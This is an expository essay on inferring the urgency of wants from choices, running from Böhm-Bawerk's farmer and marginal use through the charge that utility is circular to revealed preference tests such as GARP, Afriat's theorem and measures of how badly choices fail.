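# Inferring the urgency of wants from choices: the charge of circularity and the answer of revealed preference

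## Ranking wants by what is given up first

When people have less to spend, they cut some things before others. Economists have often read the order of the cuts as a ranking of wants by urgency, with the least urgent given up first. A want here is anything a person would use resources to obtain or keep, and its urgency is how much it matters relative to the person's other wants. The reasoning took its classic form in the Austrian school, a group of economists who followed Carl Menger of Vienna in the late nineteenth century. Versions of it appear in the later theory of consumer choice, and engineers use similar reasoning when they train AI systems on what people choose, rate or click.

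The usual illustration comes from Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889), in which a farmer alone in a forest has five sacks of grain to last until the next harvest. The first sack keeps him alive and the second keeps him strong and healthy. He feeds the third to poultry for meat and distils the fourth into brandy. Having no better use for the fifth, he feeds it to parrots that amuse him. Böhm-Bawerk rates the importance of these uses at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1 on a scale of ten. If the farmer loses a sack, he stops feeding the parrots and keeps the other four uses as before, rather than cutting every use by a fifth and going hungry to feed parrots.

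Böhm-Bawerk wrote the farmer's scale himself and worked out the sacrifice from it, but an economist watching a real farmer sees only the sacrifice and has to infer the scale. She starts with five identical sacks, any of which could serve any use, and notes the use to which the farmer puts each one. When he loses a sack, she gives the lowest rank to the use he drops. She can then place the parrots below each of the other four uses, but she needs to see more losses to rank those four against one another. If the farmer next drops the brandy, then the poultry, then the extra bread, she can rank every use against every other, which makes ten comparisons in all.

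She also assumes that the farmer acts sensibly with what he has, as Böhm-Bawerk assumes throughout, and that his scale stays the same from one loss to the next. Yet Böhm-Bawerk notes that the same person's scale differs at different times. If the farmer's tastes changed between bad harvests, his cuts would still form an orderly sequence, and she would read it as a single scale.

### What one sack is worth

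While the farmer still has all five sacks, any one of them is worth to him only the pleasure of keeping parrots, even though he lives on the grain in one of them. The sacks are alike, so he gives up the same use whichever one he loses. If mice get into the grain he had set aside for his own bread, he will bake with the parrots' grain instead. Böhm-Bawerk makes the same point with a man who gets lost while out shooting in the mountains and has two identical rolls, one for himself and one for his dog. The man will eat the dog's roll if he loses his own.

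The Austrians called the deciding use *Grenznutzen*, or marginal use. It is the least important use that a stock of a good covers, and the one its owner gives up after losing a unit. It changes with the size of the stock. Böhm-Bawerk works through the cases of five, three and one sacks, and the cases of four and two follow in the same way.

| Sacks in stock | Use the farmer gives up on losing one | Böhm-Bawerk's figure |
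|---|---|---|
| 5 | Parrots | 1 |
| 4 | Brandy | 4 |
| 3 | Poultry | 6 |
| 2 | Health and strength | 8 |
| 1 | Life | 10 |

Böhm-Bawerk therefore expected the farmer to sell a sack cheaply if he had five, ask considerably more if he had three, and refuse any price if he had only one.

A farmer with a market nearby can sell something else to replace lost grain, so the use he gives up may be of a different good. A household with a money income can absorb a loss by leaving almost any want unmet, so the relevant evidence is which item in its whole budget it cuts first.

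### Order and size

The farmer has a *preference* for brandy over parrots if he ranks brandy higher. Some writers use the word for a state of his mind, and others for a pattern in what he does. His *choice* is the act of taking one option while others are open to him. A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that a preferred option always gets a higher number. Böhm-Bawerk's 10, 8, 6, 4, 1 is a utility function for the farmer's five uses. So are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and the squares of the original figures, 100, 64, 36, 16, 1.

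If the numbers show only the order of the options, they are *ordinal*, and all three lists are equally good. *Cardinal* numbers also show the relative size of the gaps between options, and on that reading the lists conflict. In Böhm-Bawerk's figures, the step from parrots to brandy (3) is bigger than the step from health to life (2). After squaring, the steps are 15 and 36, so the step from health to life is bigger. The farmer's cuts cannot show which list is right, because he would make the same cuts in the same order under all of them.

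The Austrians were not consistent about whether the numbers they assigned to wants only ranked them or also measured their importance, as McCulloch (1977) documents in *The Austrian Theory of the Marginal Use and of Ordinal Marginal Utility*. Böhm-Bawerk added a note to a later edition saying that his figures only rank, and that a want marked 6 is not three times as important as a want marked 2. A few sections later, he argued that people can judge one pleasure to be three times as great as another, "or something very much like it". Menger wrote that by 40 and 20 he meant that one satisfaction had twice the importance of the other. Some later Austrians held without reservation that the numbers only rank. Murray Rothbard, for example, argued in an essay section on utility theory that an actual choice can show that one alternative is ranked above another, but cannot show any measurable amount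 of utility.

### Ranking sets of wants

The English economist John Hicks thought that if utility numbers only rank options, no one can say that the fifth sack adds less utility than the fourth. The marginal utility of the fifth sack is usually defined as the total utility of five sacks minus the total utility of four, and subtraction is meaningless for numbers that only show order. Hicks concluded that economists had to abandon marginal utility, along with the principle that it diminishes. McCulloch's paper is largely a reply to Hicks. To make that reply, McCulloch first had to repair the old Austrian argument.

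In the old argument, the farmer ranks the uses of his grain one at a time. With four sacks, he chooses a set of uses. He could serve everything except the parrots, or everything except the brandy, or he could leave some of the grain in the barn. Five uses make 32 possible sets, including the empty one, and his ranking of the five single uses does not determine how he ranks the 32. McCulloch therefore assumes that he ranks the sets as well. He also assumes what he calls additivity, under which the wants that two sets share do not affect which set ranks higher. A set P ranks above a set Q if and only if the wants in P but not in Q rank above the wants in Q but not in P. The set without parrots and the set without brandy both include life, health and poultry, so the farmer's ranking of the two sets depends only on how he ranks brandy against parrots. An economist watching him also needs this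 assumption to infer that ranking from his choice, because the choice itself shows only that he prefers one set to another.

Given the two assumptions, McCulloch derives what he calls the law of the marginal use: the value of a unit is the position, on the scale of sets, of the wants that depend on it. (English translations usually render *Grenznutzen* as "marginal utility", and he complains that this turns the law into the statement that marginal utility determines marginal utility.) Diminishing marginal utility then follows. In his example, a good has four possible uses, a, b, c and d, which form sixteen sets. He numbers the sets from 0, for no want satisfied, to 15, for all four. The set containing only a is number 5, b alone is 3, c alone is 2 and d alone is 1. A person with one unit uses it for a, a person with two uses them for a and b, and so on, so successive units have marginal utilities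 of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a fifth unit has none.

McCulloch takes these ranks directly from the scale, without subtracting. The total uses rank 5, 11, 14 and 15, and the differences between them, starting from zero, are 5, 6, 3 and 1, which rise before they fall. Squaring every number on the scale turns McCulloch's series of 5, 3, 2 and 1 into 25, 9, 4 and 1, which still declines, as it would under any renumbering that kept the order. Hicks's objection therefore fails against this version of marginal utility, though it holds against the version Hicks had in mind.

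McCulloch's derivation does not depend on appetite either. A person who serves the most important wants first has only less important ones left for the next unit, so the decline comes from rational choice alone. William Stanley Jevons and others had assumed instead that each further helping of the same thing gives less enjoyment, and Böhm-Bawerk agreed, citing the fourth and fifth courses of a dinner. Cases about food are awkward for McCulloch. He points out that a similar farmer in Menger's work cannot provide for his health without also providing for his life, because the second portion of bread improves his health only if he has eaten the first. Böhm-Bawerk's farmer likewise had to give up strength before life whatever he preferred, so his giving up strength first is poor evidence of a preference.

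Ranking wants by what is given up first faces a more serious problem when a want takes several units of a good to satisfy and gets no benefit from fewer. McCulloch imagines a good of which one unit satisfies want a, while want b, which is much more important, takes two units and gets no benefit from one. A person with one unit satisfies a, and a person with two satisfies b. The second unit may then be worth more than the first, so marginal utility can rise. The order in which things are given up can also reverse the order of importance. Suppose the farmer keeps a cow on his two spare sacks, and that one sack would not feed the cow but would feed some hens he cares about much less. If he loses a sack, he gets rid of the cow and buys the hens. An economist who ranked his wants by what he gave up first would wrongly put the cow below the hens. McCulloch treats such cases as exceptions and expects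 them to become insignificant in large groups, which helps in studying average demand but does little to show what a particular household cares about most.

A full ranking of sets can be additive without assigning cardinal numbers to wants. One might suspect otherwise, because the easiest way to construct an additive ranking is to give each want a number and rank the sets by their sums, and McCulloch's four-want example does fit such numbers (11, 8, 6 and 4 will do). The statistician Bruno de Finetti conjectured in 1949 that every additive ranking could come from sums. Ten years later Charles Kraft, John Pratt and A. Seidenberg found a counterexample with five wants, and McCulloch supplies another. In his ranking, b and e together come above c and d; b and c come above a and e; c and e come above b alone; and a and d come above b, c and e. If these were inequalities between sums of numbers,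 adding them up would put one a, two b's, two c's, one d and two e's on each side. The total would then have to be greater than itself, so no numbers fit.

Such cases need at least five wants, and the farmer has five. They disappear if goods and wants can be divided as finely as one likes, and cardinal numbers then follow from the ranking. McCulloch thinks assuming such divisibility is a harmless simplification for some purposes but an unrealistic foundation for the theory as a whole.

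### What the ranking was meant to explain

The Austrians wanted to explain value, not to discover what farmers care about. In particular, they wanted to solve a puzzle that had troubled economists since Adam Smith. Nobody can live without water, yet it usually costs nothing, while diamonds are expensive and have little use beyond ornament. Many writers had concluded that value could have nothing to do with usefulness and had looked for its source in labour or production costs.

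Böhm-Bawerk answered that they had ranked kinds of want, such as subsistence and ornament, when they should have ranked the particular wants that depend on a particular good on a particular occasion. Subsistence as a kind ranks far above ornament, but a third helping at dinner is also a subsistence want, and many people would give it up for something to wear. He compared the mistake to crediting a small hill near Vienna with the height of the Alpine chain it belongs to. Water is normally so plentiful that only trifling wants, or none, depend on any one glass of it, whereas diamonds are so scarce that fairly strong desires for them go unsatisfied. In a siege or on a desert journey, water becomes so scarce that even its marginal use is close to survival, and people pay enormous prices for it.

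The distinction between kinds of wants and particular wants also limits what we can infer from a cut. Böhm-Bawerk describes a good with two branches of use, one with uses of importance 10, 8, 6 and 4 and the other with uses of importance 9, 7, 5 and 3. An owner with five units serves the uses ranked at 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. If he loses a unit, he gives up the 6, which belongs to the same branch as his most important use. Similarly, a family that cuts back on food before tobacco in a lean month shows at most that the last of the food it had been buying mattered less to it than the last of the tobacco. It may still care more about eating than about tobacco.

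For the ranking to explain value, Böhm-Bawerk needed a way to establish it without relying on the choices it was supposed to explain. He ranked wants by the consequences of leaving them unsatisfied. Wants whose neglect means death come first, then those whose neglect does lasting injury to health, honour or happiness, then those whose neglect causes passing pain, and finally those whose neglect causes slight unpleasantness. Anyone can therefore know, before the farmer loses a single sack, that he will die without bread. Sixty years later, Ludwig von Mises kept the scale but dropped this basis for it. In *Human Action* (1949) he wrote that scales of value "have no independent existence apart from the actual behavior of individuals", and that observing what people do is the only way to learn about them. On that reading, the economist's only reason for calling the parrots the farmer's least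 urgent want is that the farmer gave them up first, which is why critics call the ranking circular.

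## The charge that the ranking is circular

The charge is older than *Human Action*, and much of it goes back to a sentence in *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892) by the American economist Irving Fisher: "Each individual acts as he desires." Fisher meant it to keep economists out of an argument about psychology. Jevons had used "utility" as another word for pleasure, and the economist John Elliott Cairnes objected that this made the definition of value circular. Fisher agreed that there was a circle but placed it in the psychology, not the economics. On the pleasure theory, a buyer's last dollar's worth of sugar gives him as much pleasure as his last dollar's worth of dentistry. Fisher thought this might be true as "a mere empty definition", but warned against mistaking it for a discovery about feelings. He thought economists needed to assume only that people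 desire things before they act to get them, and that psychologists should study whether the motive was pleasure, duty or fear.

Fisher then defined A as having more utility than B for a person at a given time if that person prefers A to B at that time. The postulate and this definition let him work out utilities from purchases. Suppose a man trades gallons of one good for bushels of another and stops at a certain point. His stopping shows, by the postulate, that he prefers not to buy another bushel. Another bushel therefore has less utility to him, by the definition, than the gallons he would give for it. The economist watching the farmer reasons in the same way. The farmer gives up the parrots, so he prefers the other four uses, so the parrots have the least utility.

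Alan Sweezy attacked Fisher's sentence in a 1934 article on the Austrian theory of value. Rothbard reports the attack in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) to reject it. Sweezy argued that no psychologist could test the sentence, and that economists find out what people desire only by watching what they do. He concluded that the sentence meant only "each individual acts as he acts".

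Paul Samuelson took Sweezy's side, arguing in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938) that once economists stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, utility could explain behaviour only in a circular sense. Many economists had by then moved to a more cautious theory. In 1934 Hicks and Allen, following the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, had stressed that any utility function that can be deduced from a person's indifferences is largely indeterminate. They worked instead with the rates at which a person would swap one good for another and feel neither better nor worse off. The theory had to assume that these rates change as the swapping continues, so that a farmer who keeps swapping bread for brandy asks for more and more brandy for each further loaf.

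Samuelson wondered why anyone should believe that. People who doubt that economists can observe utility by looking inward will also doubt that they can observe rates of exchange that way. The only other reason for the assumption is that it leads to the kind of demand economists find plausible, which is what they wanted to explain. He concluded that the argument was either circular or, to many people, inadmissible, and then proposed an axiom about choices alone.

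The best-known version of the charge came from the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962) she called utility "a metaphysical concept of impregnable circularity". Utility is the quality that makes people want to buy commodities, she wrote, and the fact that people want to buy them shows that they have utility. She had already questioned the concept in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition*, first published in 1933. In a chapter on why a man gives a penny for a banana, called *A Digression on the Buyer* (1969 edition), she remarked that economists usually call whatever quality causes goods to be bought utility, but that they had no perfectly satisfactory definition of it. Specialists in consumer theory largely ignored her criticism, according to Stanley Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (1978).

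### Three circles

These critics described more than one fault. An economist's reasoning can be circular in its definition of urgency, its evidence or its explanation of what the farmer does.

In the *definitional* circle, "the farmer's least urgent want" means "the want he gives up first". The statement that he gives up his least urgent want first is then true whatever he does, and as empty as "each individual acts as he acts". The definition is harmless unless readers forget that it is one, take "urgent" in its ordinary sense, and think they have learned what matters to the farmer.

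Fisher compared his definition of utility with the definition of force in mechanics. People had first understood force as the feeling of pushing and pulling, but he thought a positive science had to define it through mass, space and time. He wanted to tie utility to quantities of goods in the same way. A definition of this kind is useful when it helps predict new cases. A physicist who measures a spring's force by the acceleration it gives to one cart can predict what it will do to a cart twice as heavy. If the economist learns from the farmer's first cut only that he made it, she can't use her ranking to predict his other choices.

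The *evidential* circle can arise even if urgency means how much each use matters to the farmer, and not just the order of his cuts. If his cuts are the only evidence of how much each use matters, nobody could discover that he had given up a more important use before a less important one. Böhm-Bawerk's ranking of wants by the harm of neglecting them provides some other evidence, though it is little help in comparing brandy with parrots. An economist could also ask the farmer. Rothbard rejected this, arguing that people value things differently when they talk about them than when they choose, and that they may not tell the truth. He may be right about questionnaires, but without them the economist has even less to check the cuts against.

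The *explanatory* circle appears when an economist uses the ranking to say why the farmer acted. She says he stopped feeding the parrots because he cared about them least, and she knows this because he stopped feeding them. Her explanation adds nothing to the report that he stopped. She could avoid the circle by using the ranking only to record what he did. Club Troppo's *What is utility?* (2009), a blog post on how the concept changed, makes a similar distinction. In modern theory a person may hold preferences for any reason, and the notion of utility is so thin that it is not clearly circular in itself. The charge of circularity is stronger when economists use utility to explain something.

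Sweezy's rewording of Fisher describes a circular definition. Robinson's complaint concerns both evidence and explanation, since she describes utility as the cause of buying and then points out that the buying is the evidence for it. Naked Capitalism's *Joan Robinson's "Introduction to Modern Economics"* (2014), a post about one of her textbooks, objects that "search efficiency", a concept in a seminar on labour markets, could not be defined without circular reasoning and also gave no testable predictions. Those are separate faults, as the example of force shows, and an economist can sometimes fix the lack of predictions while keeping the definition.

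### The circle through prices

An older complaint about marginal utility was that it explains prices by valuations that already depend on prices. The Russian Marxist Nikolai Bukharin made this complaint in *Economic Theory of the Leisure Class* (1919), using Böhm-Bawerk's own example of a stolen winter overcoat. A well-off owner buys another for forty florins and spends less on luxuries, so the coat is worth to him only the luxuries he gives up. Böhm-Bawerk was inclined to think that most valuations are of this kind. Bukharin objected that the owner's valuation depends on the coat's market price, which Böhm-Bawerk was trying to derive from such valuations. Böhm-Bawerk had already replied that the valuations resting on an expected price are different from those that form the price. He compared them to the votes of a party's members, who first decide a question among themselves and must then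 vote in parliament as the majority decided. The private votes explain the decision, which in turn explains the public votes, so the explanation is not circular. Bukharin answered that each set of valuations rests on another set that also depends on prices, so the explanation never ends.

Fisher had already described a way out in 1892. Each buyer takes the price as given and adjusts how much he buys, while the price itself depends on all the buyers and the supply. With *n* buyers of one good, there are *n* unknown quantities and *n* unknown marginal utilities. Fisher used 2*n* equations to determine them together: *n* link each buyer's marginal utility to his quantity, one makes the quantities add up to the supply, and *n* − 1 make the marginal utilities, measured in money, equal. This removes the circularity in explaining prices if each buyer's utility curve is known. How economists can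 know the curves is a separate problem, and the one the farmer example raises. An economist who watches what a household cuts at posted prices need not explain the prices, but she can still argue in a circle about the household's wants.

### One loss and two

If the farmer loses one of his five sacks, the economist would rank whichever of the five uses he drops as the lowest, so her method fits any choice he could make.

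Further losses in the same year do not help. He could give up the five uses in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, and she could turn each into a complete ranking. He would live to finish only the 24 in which the sack that keeps him alive goes last, but that limit comes from his need for food, and her method would accept the other 96 as well. None of the 120 can produce a contradiction, because she learns from each loss only that the use he drops ranks below those he keeps. All ten comparisons therefore put an earlier cut below a later one, and no pair of uses is compared twice, so her ranking only restates the order of the cuts.

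Suppose that the next year he again harvests five sacks and loses one in similar circumstances, but drops the brandy and keeps the parrots, the reverse of his choice the year before. No ranking that puts one of the two above the other could produce both cuts, so he did not follow the same strict ranking in both years. This conclusion does not depend on McCulloch's assumption of additivity, because the farmer chose differently between the same two sets of uses. The economist could still call him indifferent between brandy and parrots, since a tie allows either cut. If he had dropped the parrots again, his choice would have fitted the stable ranking, whereas dropping any of the other four uses would have contradicted it. Over a full second run of losses, only one of the 120 possible orders of cuts would have matched the first run.

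Even if "least urgent" still means only "given up first", she makes a substantive claim when she says the same want will be least urgent next year. She gets this claim by adding to the definition the assumption that the ranking does not change.

The test also depends on which circumstances count as alike. The farmer may have been lonely in the second winter and wanted the parrots for company, or he may have had brandy left over from the first. Either would be a good reason not to compare the two years. But she has to say beforehand which differences would matter, because if she looks for one only after the cuts conflict, and accepts any she finds, she can defend every ranking and the test can never show one to be wrong.

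If he drops the parrots both times, she has evidence of a stable pattern, but not yet of its cause. A farmer who cuts his uses in the order his father taught him, without ever asking which he cares about most, would also pass the test every year.

Fisher's measure of utility contains a similar check. He assumed at first that the utility of a good depends only on the quantity of that good. Suppose a man who eats 100 loaves a year values the last loaf as highly as a certain small amount of oil. If he ate 150 loaves and had the same oil as before, he would value the last loaf only as highly as half that amount. Fisher then counts the hundredth loaf as twice as useful as the hundred-and-fiftieth. He proved that, given his assumption, the ratio must be the same whichever other good replaces the oil. If oil gave a ratio of two and cloth gave a ratio of three, the assumption would be false, so the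 man's preferences can refute it even though Fisher defines utility by them.

### Rothbard's reply

Rothbard defended Fisher's sentence without offering any test of it. He thought that Sweezy had borrowed his standard from physics, where it belongs. Physicists can isolate facts in a laboratory, but they have to guess at the laws that explain them, so they test each law by its consequences. Rothbard thought that economists meet only complicated historical events, which cannot confirm or refute a law, but that they already know that people act and use means to reach the ends they prefer, and can reason from that. Unlike the motion of stones and planets, action is by its very concept motivated by desire, so an economist can know that the farmer desires something before looking at what he does, and then deduce the specific desires from his acts. In Rothbard's examples, a man who spends an hour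 at a concert instead of a movie ranks the concert higher, and a man who spends five dollars on a shirt prefers it to any other use of the money.

Mises, whom Rothbard was following, regarded the principle that people act to attain their goals as a synthetic *a priori* judgment, Kant's term for an informative statement about the world that we do not learn from observation. Moscati (2005), in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*, points out that Kant claimed the same status for the basic statements of Euclid's geometry and Newton's physics, and that later science discredited his claim. That is a reason to be wary of Mises's principle, but we can test the reply even if we grant the principle.

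The premise that an act has a purpose answers part of the definitional charge. If the farmer trips and spills a sack into the river, he has lost grain without choosing anything. Fisher's "each individual acts as he desires" is more informative than Sweezy's version, "each individual acts as he acts", because it distinguishes that accident from the farmer's decision to stop feeding the parrots.

The reply gives the ranking much less support. The farmer's action implies that he desires something, but not that he ranks parrots below brandy, because he would also have been acting if he had given up the brandy. Rothbard's argument that economists can know their axioms without testing them does not extend to the ranking, which is a claim about one man. Rothbard himself infers specific desires from acts. His method would produce a ranking from any of the five cuts, and no cut could show that the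 ranking was wrong.

Rothbard also cannot use the second year as a test, because he rejects the assumption that the farmer's scale stays constant. An act reveals part of a person's scale at the time of the act, he argues, and there is "no warrant" for assuming that the scale stays the same afterwards. If the farmer drops the parrots one year and the brandy the next, Rothbard can say that the farmer's scale has changed. He is right that people may change their minds without being irrational. Following Mises, he distinguishes constancy, which means keeping the same scale over time, from consistency, which means that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. He allows that a breach of consistency might be called irrational. But on his terms, no one could show that the farmer had been inconsistent. To see the farmer choose A over B, B over C and C over A, an economist has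 to watch three choices at three different times, and each could come from a different scale.

The same doubt applies to the losses within a single year. If the farmer's scale may change between cuts, the economist cannot combine the ten comparisons into one ranking of his five wants. She knows only which use came last each time he had to choose.

Rothbard and Mises would not have thought it a weakness that no act could refute their theory. Mises wrote in *Epistemological Problems of Economics* that the elementary laws of value are "valid without exception for all human action". But laws that hold for every act hold both for a farmer who drops the parrots and for one who drops the brandy, so an economist cannot use them to work out which farmer she is watching. To predict his next cut from his last one, she has to assume that something about him stays the same. Charles Kennedy, a follower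 of Samuelson whom Rothbard quotes, conceded that no respectable science would accept the assumption of consistency, by which Rothbard takes him to mean constancy. Kennedy kept the assumption because he thought utility theory would have no useful purpose without it, and Rothbard accused him of giving up truth for "a spurious usefulness".

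## Revealed preference as a test that choices can fail

With sacks of grain, the economist has to wait a year before the farmer faces the same comparison again. She can get evidence much faster from purchases at posted prices, because a buyer turns down every other combination of goods that the same money would have bought. The choices made on just two shopping trips can therefore contradict each other. Samuelson's 1938 axiom defines when they do, using only prices and quantities.

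Suppose the farmer now lives near a market and spends nine florins a month on cheese and brandy. In May, cheese costs 2 florins a pound and brandy 1 florin a pint, and he buys four pounds of cheese and one pint of brandy, or (4,1). In June the prices are reversed, and he buys (1,4). But (1,4) would have cost six florins in May, so he turned it down when he could afford it. In June he turned down (4,1), which would also have cost six.

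Economists say that one basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the buyer chose it when he could have afforded the other. Samuelson's rule, now known as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that no two different baskets are each revealed preferred to the other. The farmer's May purchase reveals (4,1) preferred to (1,4) and his June purchase reveals the reverse, so he breaks the axiom.

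When the farmer gave up parrots one year and brandy the next, the economist could still call him indifferent between the two. But indifference can explain any choice. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that a utility function giving every basket the same number fits every possible set of purchases. Economists therefore add an assumption called *local non-satiation*, which says that whatever basket a buyer has, some slightly different one would suit him better. This assumption rules out indifference in May, when buying (1,4) would have left him three florins. If he liked (1,4) as much as (4,1), he could have bought (1,4), spent the remaining money on something more, and ended up better off than he did.

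### Chains and ties

The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so a buyer can satisfy it and still choose inconsistently across three or more baskets. Suppose the farmer has two florins a week for three weeks and buys one unit of one good each week.

| Week | Price of cheese | Price of brandy | Price of tobacco | He buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Cheese |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Brandy |
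| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Tobacco |

In the first week he buys cheese although brandy is cheaper, in the second he buys brandy although tobacco is cheaper, and in the third he buys tobacco although cheese is cheaper. He cannot afford cheese in the week he buys brandy, so he never chooses brandy over cheese. The same holds for the other two pairs, so he satisfies the weak axiom. But no ranking can put cheese above brandy, brandy above tobacco and tobacco above cheese.

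The economist Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with the *strong axiom*, which forbids such cycles of any length. To test for this, an economist follows the chain of comparisons from one basket to the next and checks that it never leads back to its start. A cycle without a direct reversal requires at least three goods, because with two goods every cycle contains a pair of baskets that the buyer reverses directly.

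The strong axiom is too strict about ties. If prices stay at their May level and the farmer buys (4,1) one month and (2,5) the next, each basket costs nine florins, so he could have bought either one in both months. He violates both the weak and the strong axiom, though he may simply like the two baskets equally. Hal Varian's *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP, 1982) allows such ties. It forbids a cycle only if at least one step is strict, meaning that the rejected basket would have cost less than the buyer spent. The farmer's original purchases violate GARP as well, because both steps are strict.

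### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who is never satiated and always buys the affordable basket with the highest utility will satisfy GARP. Utility cannot rise from one basket to the next along a chain of revealed preferences, and it must fall at a strict step, so a forbidden cycle would give the first basket a higher utility than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) treats this theorem as the culmination of the work Samuelson began.

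Afriat's theorem involves two numbers for each purchase. U is the utility of the basket, and λ, which must be positive, is how much utility an extra florin was worth at the time. Let xᵢ be the basket bought on occasion i and pᵢ the prices that day, so that pⱼ·xᵢ is what basket i would have cost on occasion j. The purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers such that, for every pair of occasions,

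Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

In words, basket i can be better than basket j by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost on occasion j. If basket i would have cost less than basket j on that occasion, it must be worse.

The farmer bought (4,1) in May and (1,4) in June. Each basket would have cost three florins less in the other month. With May as occasion 1 and June as occasion 2, the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁. Each basket would have to be worse than the other, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

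Now suppose he had bought (2,5) in May and (1,4) in June. Each basket again cost nine florins when he bought it. He could have bought the June basket in May for six, but the May basket would have cost twelve in June, more than he had. The inequalities become U₁ ≤ U₂ + 3λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁, which hold if U₁ is 3, U₂ is 0 and both λs are 1.

The economist can use these numbers to assign a utility to every basket, including those he never bought. For each occasion, she takes the utility of the basket he bought and adds λ times the extra cost of the new basket at that day's prices. The new basket's utility is the lower of the two results. For *c* pounds of cheese and *b* pints of brandy, this is the smaller of 2*c* + *b* − 6 and *c* + 2*b* − 9. No basket he could afford in May has a utility above 3, since 2*c* + *b* was at most nine, and no basket he could afford in June has a utility above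 0. The baskets he bought have exactly these utilities, so the function fits both purchases. Other numbers would also fit his choices. If λ₂ is 2 instead of 1, U₁ can be anything from 3 to 6, so the gap of 3 does not measure how much more he wants the May basket.

The hard part of the proof is showing that the numbers exist whenever there is no forbidden cycle. Dziewulski and colleagues construct each number from the ones before it. Anyone testing a real set of purchases can have a computer search for the numbers, which is a simple linear programming problem.

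Afriat's theorem applies to a finite list of purchases, which is all an economist ever has, and it lets the economist test them without first guessing the shape of the utility function. It also shows that maximising utility implies nothing more about such purchases than GARP. A buyer who passes GARP will therefore pass any other test of utility maximisation, unless that test assumes more about his wants than that he is never satiated.

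This bears on Samuelson's question of why anyone should believe that a person who keeps swapping bread for brandy asks for more and more brandy for each further loaf. The utility function Afriat constructs is concave, and someone with a concave utility function never asks for less brandy per loaf as the swapping goes on. Any purchases that pass GARP therefore fit this weak version of the assumption, and purchases can refute it only by refuting utility maximisation altogether. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, trace this to the fact that we see only the basket a person picks, which does not show that he would have been less happy with another.

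The test needs more care when goods come only in large units. The farmer may have three florins left and nothing to spend them on, so he could be indifferent between a cheap basket and an expensive one. Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Matthew Polisson and John Quah that a person who maximises utility can fail GARP if every good comes in whole units. The problem disappears if he can also buy at least one good in any quantity, even if the economist never sees him buy it.

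### How badly a set of choices fails

GARP is a yes-or-no test, and one small slip in a hundred purchases is enough to fail it. Suppose the farmer had bought (3.1, 2.8) in May and (2.8, 3.1) in June. Each month he could have bought the other month's basket for 8.70 florins instead of the nine he spent, so his choices contradict each other, but only by 0.30 florins. He still fails GARP, just as he would if he had bought (4,1) and (1,4).

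Afriat proposed a measure of how far purchases are from passing, usually called the critical cost-efficiency index. The economist picks a fraction *e* between 0 and 1 and counts a basket as rejected only if it would have cost at most *e* times what the buyer spent. At *e* = 1, this is ordinary GARP. As she lowers *e*, she ignores more comparisons, starting with those closest in cost, until no forbidden cycle remains. The index is the highest *e* at which the purchases pass.

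The farmer spends nine florins when he buys (4,1) and again when he buys (1,4), and each time the basket he rejects costs six. Both comparisons are strict as long as 9*e* is more than six. At *e* = 2/3, 9*e* equals the cost of the rejected basket, so neither comparison is strict and the choices satisfy GARP. His index is therefore 2/3. The near miss with (3.1, 2.8) scores about 0.97, and the three-week cycle of cheese, brandy and tobacco scores 1/2.

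An index of 2/3 means that some utility function ranks each basket a person chose at least as high as any basket costing up to two-thirds of what he spent, but that he may have missed a better one among the more expensive baskets he could afford. Because the index depends on the worst cycle in the data, a person who makes one big mistake can score lower than a person who makes many small ones, as Choi, Kariv and colleagues point out in the appendix to *Who Is (More) Rational?*.

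They also describe two alternatives. Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks looked for the largest consistent set of a person's choices, which for the farmer is one purchase out of two. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum measured how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. Suppose a trader bought each of the farmer's baskets at the other month's prices and sold it to him at the prices he actually paid. The trader would pay six florins and receive nine for each basket, making a total profit of six florins on the farmer's spending of eighteen.

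### Passing by accident

If the farmer passes the test, the economist has to ask how easily he could have failed. His budget lines for May and June cross at three pounds of cheese and three pints of brandy. He fails only if he buys both more than three pounds of cheese in May, when cheese is expensive, and more than three pints of brandy in June, when brandy is expensive.

Suppose he had no preferences and picked a point on each line at random, with every point equally likely. In May he could buy anything from 0 to 4.5 pounds of cheese, so he would buy more than three pounds one time in three. In June he would buy more than three pints of brandy just as often. He would fail the test only when he did both, which would happen one time in nine.

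A consistent farmer always passes, and one who chooses at random passes eight times in nine, so a pass should barely change the economist's mind if she was unsure which she was watching. The grain gave her a better test, because a farmer who gave up the five uses of his grain in a random order each year would repeat the first year's order only once in 120 years on average.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used random choice of this kind to measure the *power* of a revealed preference test, which is the chance that it rejects choices that do not come from the rule it is meant to detect. For the farmer's two months, the power is 1/9. Power depends on the budgets people face and can be zero. If the farmer had twenty florins in June instead of nine, he could afford every May basket in June, but no basket that used up his June money would have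 been affordable in May, so he could not contradict himself whatever he bought.

Annual national spending data can also give a weak test. Incomes tend to rise from year to year while relative prices stay fairly steady, so each year's budget may contain nearly all of the one before. Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford made this point in 2003, according to *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013). Blundell and his colleagues used statistical estimates to project households' choices onto budgets that would give a stronger test, and the projected choices still largely passed.

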